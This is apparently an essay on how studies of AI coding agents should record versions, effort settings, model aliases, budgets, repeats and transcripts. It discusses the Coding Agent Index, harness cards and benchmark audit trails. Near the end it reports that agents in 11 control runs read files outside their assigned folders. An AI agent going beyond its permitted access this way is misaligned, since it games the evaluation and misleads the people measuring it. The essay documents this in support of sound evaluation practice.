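| Reasoning effort | Product default | High and low | Medium on subscriptions, provider's default elsewhere | Varies by listed variant |
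| Tools | Default file, shell and search tools | — | Web tools off | — |
| Access route | — | — | Subscription, or OpenRouter with one fixed host per model | — |
| Dates of runs | — | Creation time in each run's record | — | — |
| Budget | — | Time limit in each task's specification | Six hours, not counting waits caused by the provider | — |
| Repeats | One session per task | Two builds per task, three inspections of each | One run per agent | Three attempts per task |
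| Released material | Findings and evidence for each task | Generated code and run records | Graders, final models, scores of saved checkpoints | Scores, costs, token use and run times |

### Version and effort

Lin pinned Claude Code 2.1.114, and Anthropic did not remove its harmful length limits until 2.1.116. The four configurations that ran Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6 therefore probably worked under those limits. In Lin's results, other agents needed the least reading to understand programs written by GPT-5.5 in Codex. Because Lin recorded the version, readers can see that the length limits may have contributed to Claude Code's weaker results, but they can't tell by how much.

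Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code 2.1.270 and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code 2.1.223. Fable 5.1 scored 0.515 and Opus 5 scored 0.440, but the gap includes any effect of the updates between the two releases. They could not have used the older release for both models, because Fable 5.1 requires version 2.1.257 or later.

Effort levels matter most for claims about efficiency. At high effort, Opus 4.7 used an average of 913,000 tokens to inspect one of Lin's programs, while GPT-5.5 used 547,000. At low effort, Opus 4.7 used 521,000, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 at high effort. A paper that omitted the effort levels could therefore report either product as using fewer tokens. Even matching labels are only a rough guide, since vendors may define "high" differently.

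Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks and left the effort setting at its default. When Anthropic released version 2.1.96, that default depended on the account type and the model. They report major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, but another group that repeated the audit at a different effort level might get a different rate from the same tasks.

### A model alias can change its meaning

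Claude Code accepts either a full model name or an alias such as "opus". *Available models*, an early version of Anthropic's documentation, defined "opus" as Opus 4.1, and a later version defined it as Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Model configuration* now lists Opus 5.5 for customers of Anthropic's own API, but still Opus 4.6 for Microsoft Foundry users. Two groups could run the same command on the same day and test different models, so a study also needs to state how it accessed the model.

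The model that an alias selects also depends on the Claude Code release, with older versions selecting older models. In the benchmark audit, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues write that "opus" resolved to Opus 4.7 in their pinned version, 2.1.96. But Anthropic released that version between April 7 and April 10, before it released Opus 4.7 on April 16. If aliases already depended on the release, "opus" would have selected Opus 4.6 unless the researchers had overridden it.

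The researchers may be able to settle this from their own files, because they saved Claude Code's output as JSON and calculated costs from it. Anthropic says the result message includes a modelUsage field, which shows the model that actually ran. Claude Code omits its usual warning about replacing a requested model when the output is JSON, so Anthropic recommends checking this field.

A full name such as claude-opus-5-5 avoids most of the problem. Fable 5 is an exception. If a user's personal settings contain its full name, Claude Code 2.1.257 and later versions change it to the alias "fable", which now usually means Fable 5.1. The same name in a project's settings does not change. Requests to a Fable model can also go to another model automatically if a safety filter flags them. A study should therefore record both the model it requested and the model that answered.

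### Tools, dates, budgets and repeats

Zhang, Liu and colleagues turned off web access in their main comparison, then reran Fable 5.1 with different information available. With access to literature and data sources, its final score was 0.386, compared with 0.515 offline and 0.378 for a published climate model. A reader who saw only the lower score would think the agent had roughly matched existing work. Each condition had one run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

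Lin's records include the creation time of every run. If a vendor later admits to a server fault, a reader could remove the affected runs and recalculate the results. Without those times, the fault would put the whole comparison in doubt.

Studies also need to define what counts toward a time budget. The climate study's six-hour budget excludes up to six hours of pauses caused by exhausted quotas and temporary service failures, so a run could take twelve hours by the clock. If another group counted the pauses, an agent on a busy service would have less time to work and might score lower.

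GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 scored 0.443, 0.442 and 0.440 on the climate task. Each agent ran only once, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn against ranking agents on differences of about 0.01.

### Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index

The Coding Agent Index ranks whole products. Each entry is a product with a particular model and settings, so one product can appear several times. Artificial Analysis also plans a separate comparison of harnesses but has not yet published it.

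The index has three components. FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 software engineering tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 command-line tasks, and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about code. Every variant attempts each task three times. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts, then the tasks within each component, and finally the three components:

index = (FrontierCode score + Terminal-Bench score + SWE-Atlas score) ÷ 3

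Attempts at the second and third components either pass or fail. On FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all. Because the components have equal weight, one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task.

If each component is a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error of the index is at most about 2.9 points.

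Artificial Analysis also reports cost, time, token use and safety refusals, and it gives zero to attempts that would have passed but broke the integrity rules. This is useful to a buyer, but it calculates costs from API prices, which may not match what a subscriber pays.

When the tests that make up an index change, its old and new scores are no longer comparable. In an invented example, product A scores 70, 60 and 50 on three tests, for an index of 60. Product B scores 60, 60 and 57, for an index of 59. The evaluator then replaces the third test with a harder one, on which A scores 20 and B scores 33. The indices become 50 and 51. Both products seem to have got worse and B has overtaken A, although neither product has changed.

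Artificial Analysis warns that its index scores are best compared within the current set of components, and keeps a version history on its methodology page. Anyone who quotes the index should give its version and the date. To link scores from two versions, the evaluator would have to run the same product variants on both.

### A harness card and an audit trail

The harness card that Zhang and colleagues proposed has seven layers, each with a minimum set of fields. The next table compares the card with what Wang, Bianchi and colleagues disclose about Claude Code.

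| Layer | Main fields on the card | Disclosed in the benchmark audit |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | Sandbox limited to the task's files and a read-only copy of the benchmark |
| Tools | Tool list, descriptions, error format | Default tools, none added |
| Context | Size limit, compression, retrieval, memory | New session for each task, otherwise product defaults |
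| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation | One prompt per session, default loop |
| Observability | Logs, traces, checkpoints | Results in JSON, with token counts |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests | Required output format, manual review of samples |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | All permission requests approved automatically inside the sandbox |

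The researchers control execution and governance, so they can describe these layers fairly fully. Much of the rest is "default", which has a definite meaning only if the version is known, but the card's minimum fields omit the version number, the exact model, the access route, the date and the number of repeats. The card suits a harness whose code the researchers wrote themselves. For a commercial product, it requires details that are hard to find and leaves out some that are easy to record. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment used each model's default API configuration, and their list of model settings doesn't include reasoning effort.

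In the climate study, the scheduling wrapper stopped Claude Code from finishing early and reminded it to check its model again. A group that ran the same version without this reminder might get a weaker result. Most descriptions of commercial agents leave out this kind of detail, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the mechanism and released their prompts, so others can copy it.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, a November 2026 essay by Ganhotra, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would describe the benchmark rather than the agent, which Zhang and colleagues' card covers. It would state how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the evaluators did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the evaluator would also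 report a separate score for that part.

SWE-bench Pro shows why such a record would help. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, then audited its 731 public tasks, found about 30% of them broken and withdrew the recommendation in July. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found faults in 31% of the 731 tasks, major ones in 85 and only minor ones in another 142. The two rates are close, but OpenAI did not publish a label for each task, as Ganhotra points out, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the audits flagged the same tasks. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, so they evidently used a stricter standard.

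### Cost, secrecy and terms of use

Studies could record most of the entries missing from the first table at no cost. Claude Code prints its version on request, and its output can include the model and token counts. Repeating runs is more expensive. In the climate study, running each of the six OpenRouter models once cost about $214 in total, so two more runs of each would have cost more than $400.

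Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on their variance experiment, but a similar one with expensive models and long tasks could cost far more. Automated audits averaged about $0.60 per task, or roughly $20,000 for all 34,285 tasks. The audits' findings also need human review. When people checked 56 of the major faults Claude Code reported, they fully confirmed 73%.

Vendors' secrecy is harder to overcome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have strong competitive reasons to build distinctive harnesses, so a vendor may not want to publish the details. A disclosure standard should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer, because excluding every product with gaps in its record would rule out many that people use.

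Ganhotra also wants audit trails for vendors' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Publishing the tasks could leak the answers, but OpenAI could still report how many tasks people reviewed and how many they rejected.

Terms of use limit what researchers can share. Lin used the products under their providers' terms and released the code for the test software, but not the vendors' CLIs. Anyone repeating the runs must get those programs and an account from each vendor.

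Disclosure alone does not make a comparison fair. A team could try ten configurations of its own agent, publish a complete card for the best one and leave the baseline at its default settings. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of selection as an unsolved problem. Readers could at least detect it if the team reported every configuration it tried.

### What no record can restore

Researchers can record their own settings and save the requests that a coding CLI sends, but they cannot record the settings or hidden instructions that a vendor applies on its servers. Even a complete record would not make the service that produced the results available again.

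Even a full model name does not identify the exact build. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by allowing only one host for each model they used through OpenRouter. Lin recorded the seeds that determined the order of the answer options but could not control the randomness in the providers' models. Once a vendor withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with its deep-research models, earlier runs cannot be repeated, even if they were fully recorded.

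According to Lin, other researchers can reproduce the published analysis exactly from the stored records. But if they run the agents again, they should treat the results as new evidence, because the models, products and endpoints may have changed.

Evaluators also can't recover data they didn't save at the time, which is why the climate study is missing GPT-5.6 Sol's token use.

### What saved outputs and transcripts allow others to check

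Checking transcripts changed the result of Lin's control test. The test measured how much agents could guess from general knowledge by having them answer the questions without seeing the program. They scored 94.5%, compared with 96.7% for agents that had the code, so access to the code seemed to help a little. But the transcripts showed that agents in 11 of the 72 control runs had read files outside their assigned folders. Without those runs, the control score rose to 97.2% and the apparent benefit disappeared.

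The 11 runs averaged only about 80%, so searching for suspiciously high scores would not have found them. Lin concluded that accuracy on these questions could not measure how clear a program was, and instead relied on how much the agents had to read.

Saved outputs can also explain a failure. Seven of the 48 programs in Lin's study failed an automated build check. Without rerunning any agent, Lin examined the stored files and found that six contained working code one folder below the expected place, while the seventh contained no source code. In those six cases the agents had broken a layout rule, a much smaller fault than writing code that does not build.

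Readers can see how much a ranking depends on the scoring rule when a study reports the scores of intermediate versions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues told the agents that their best saved model would count but ranked them by their final one. Opus 5 came fifth with 0.440, but its best model would have placed it second with 0.508. Counting best models would also have increased the number of agents that beat the published climate model from six to eight. Ranking by the final model does, however, avoid using the hidden graders to choose each agent's best version.

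The climate models are also programs that anyone can run. Even if every product in the study had disappeared, another group could test the models on El Niño data from after 2024, which the original grading did not use. Others can do less with a saved research report, but they can still regrade it and check any sources that remain available.

With full transcripts, other researchers could take further measurements and check which model answered, whether the effort setting took effect and whether the agent looked up the answers. For example, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how often an agent gets back on track within one, three, five or ten steps of an error. They did not calculate this for their own experiment, but anyone with sufficiently detailed logs could.

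Zhang, Liu and colleagues checked their transcripts and found no network use except to install software packages. Their list of released material does not include the transcripts, so readers have to trust that check. However, publishing transcripts can expose a benchmark's questions and answers to later agents. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some tasks private or by giving the full transcripts only to independent reviewers.
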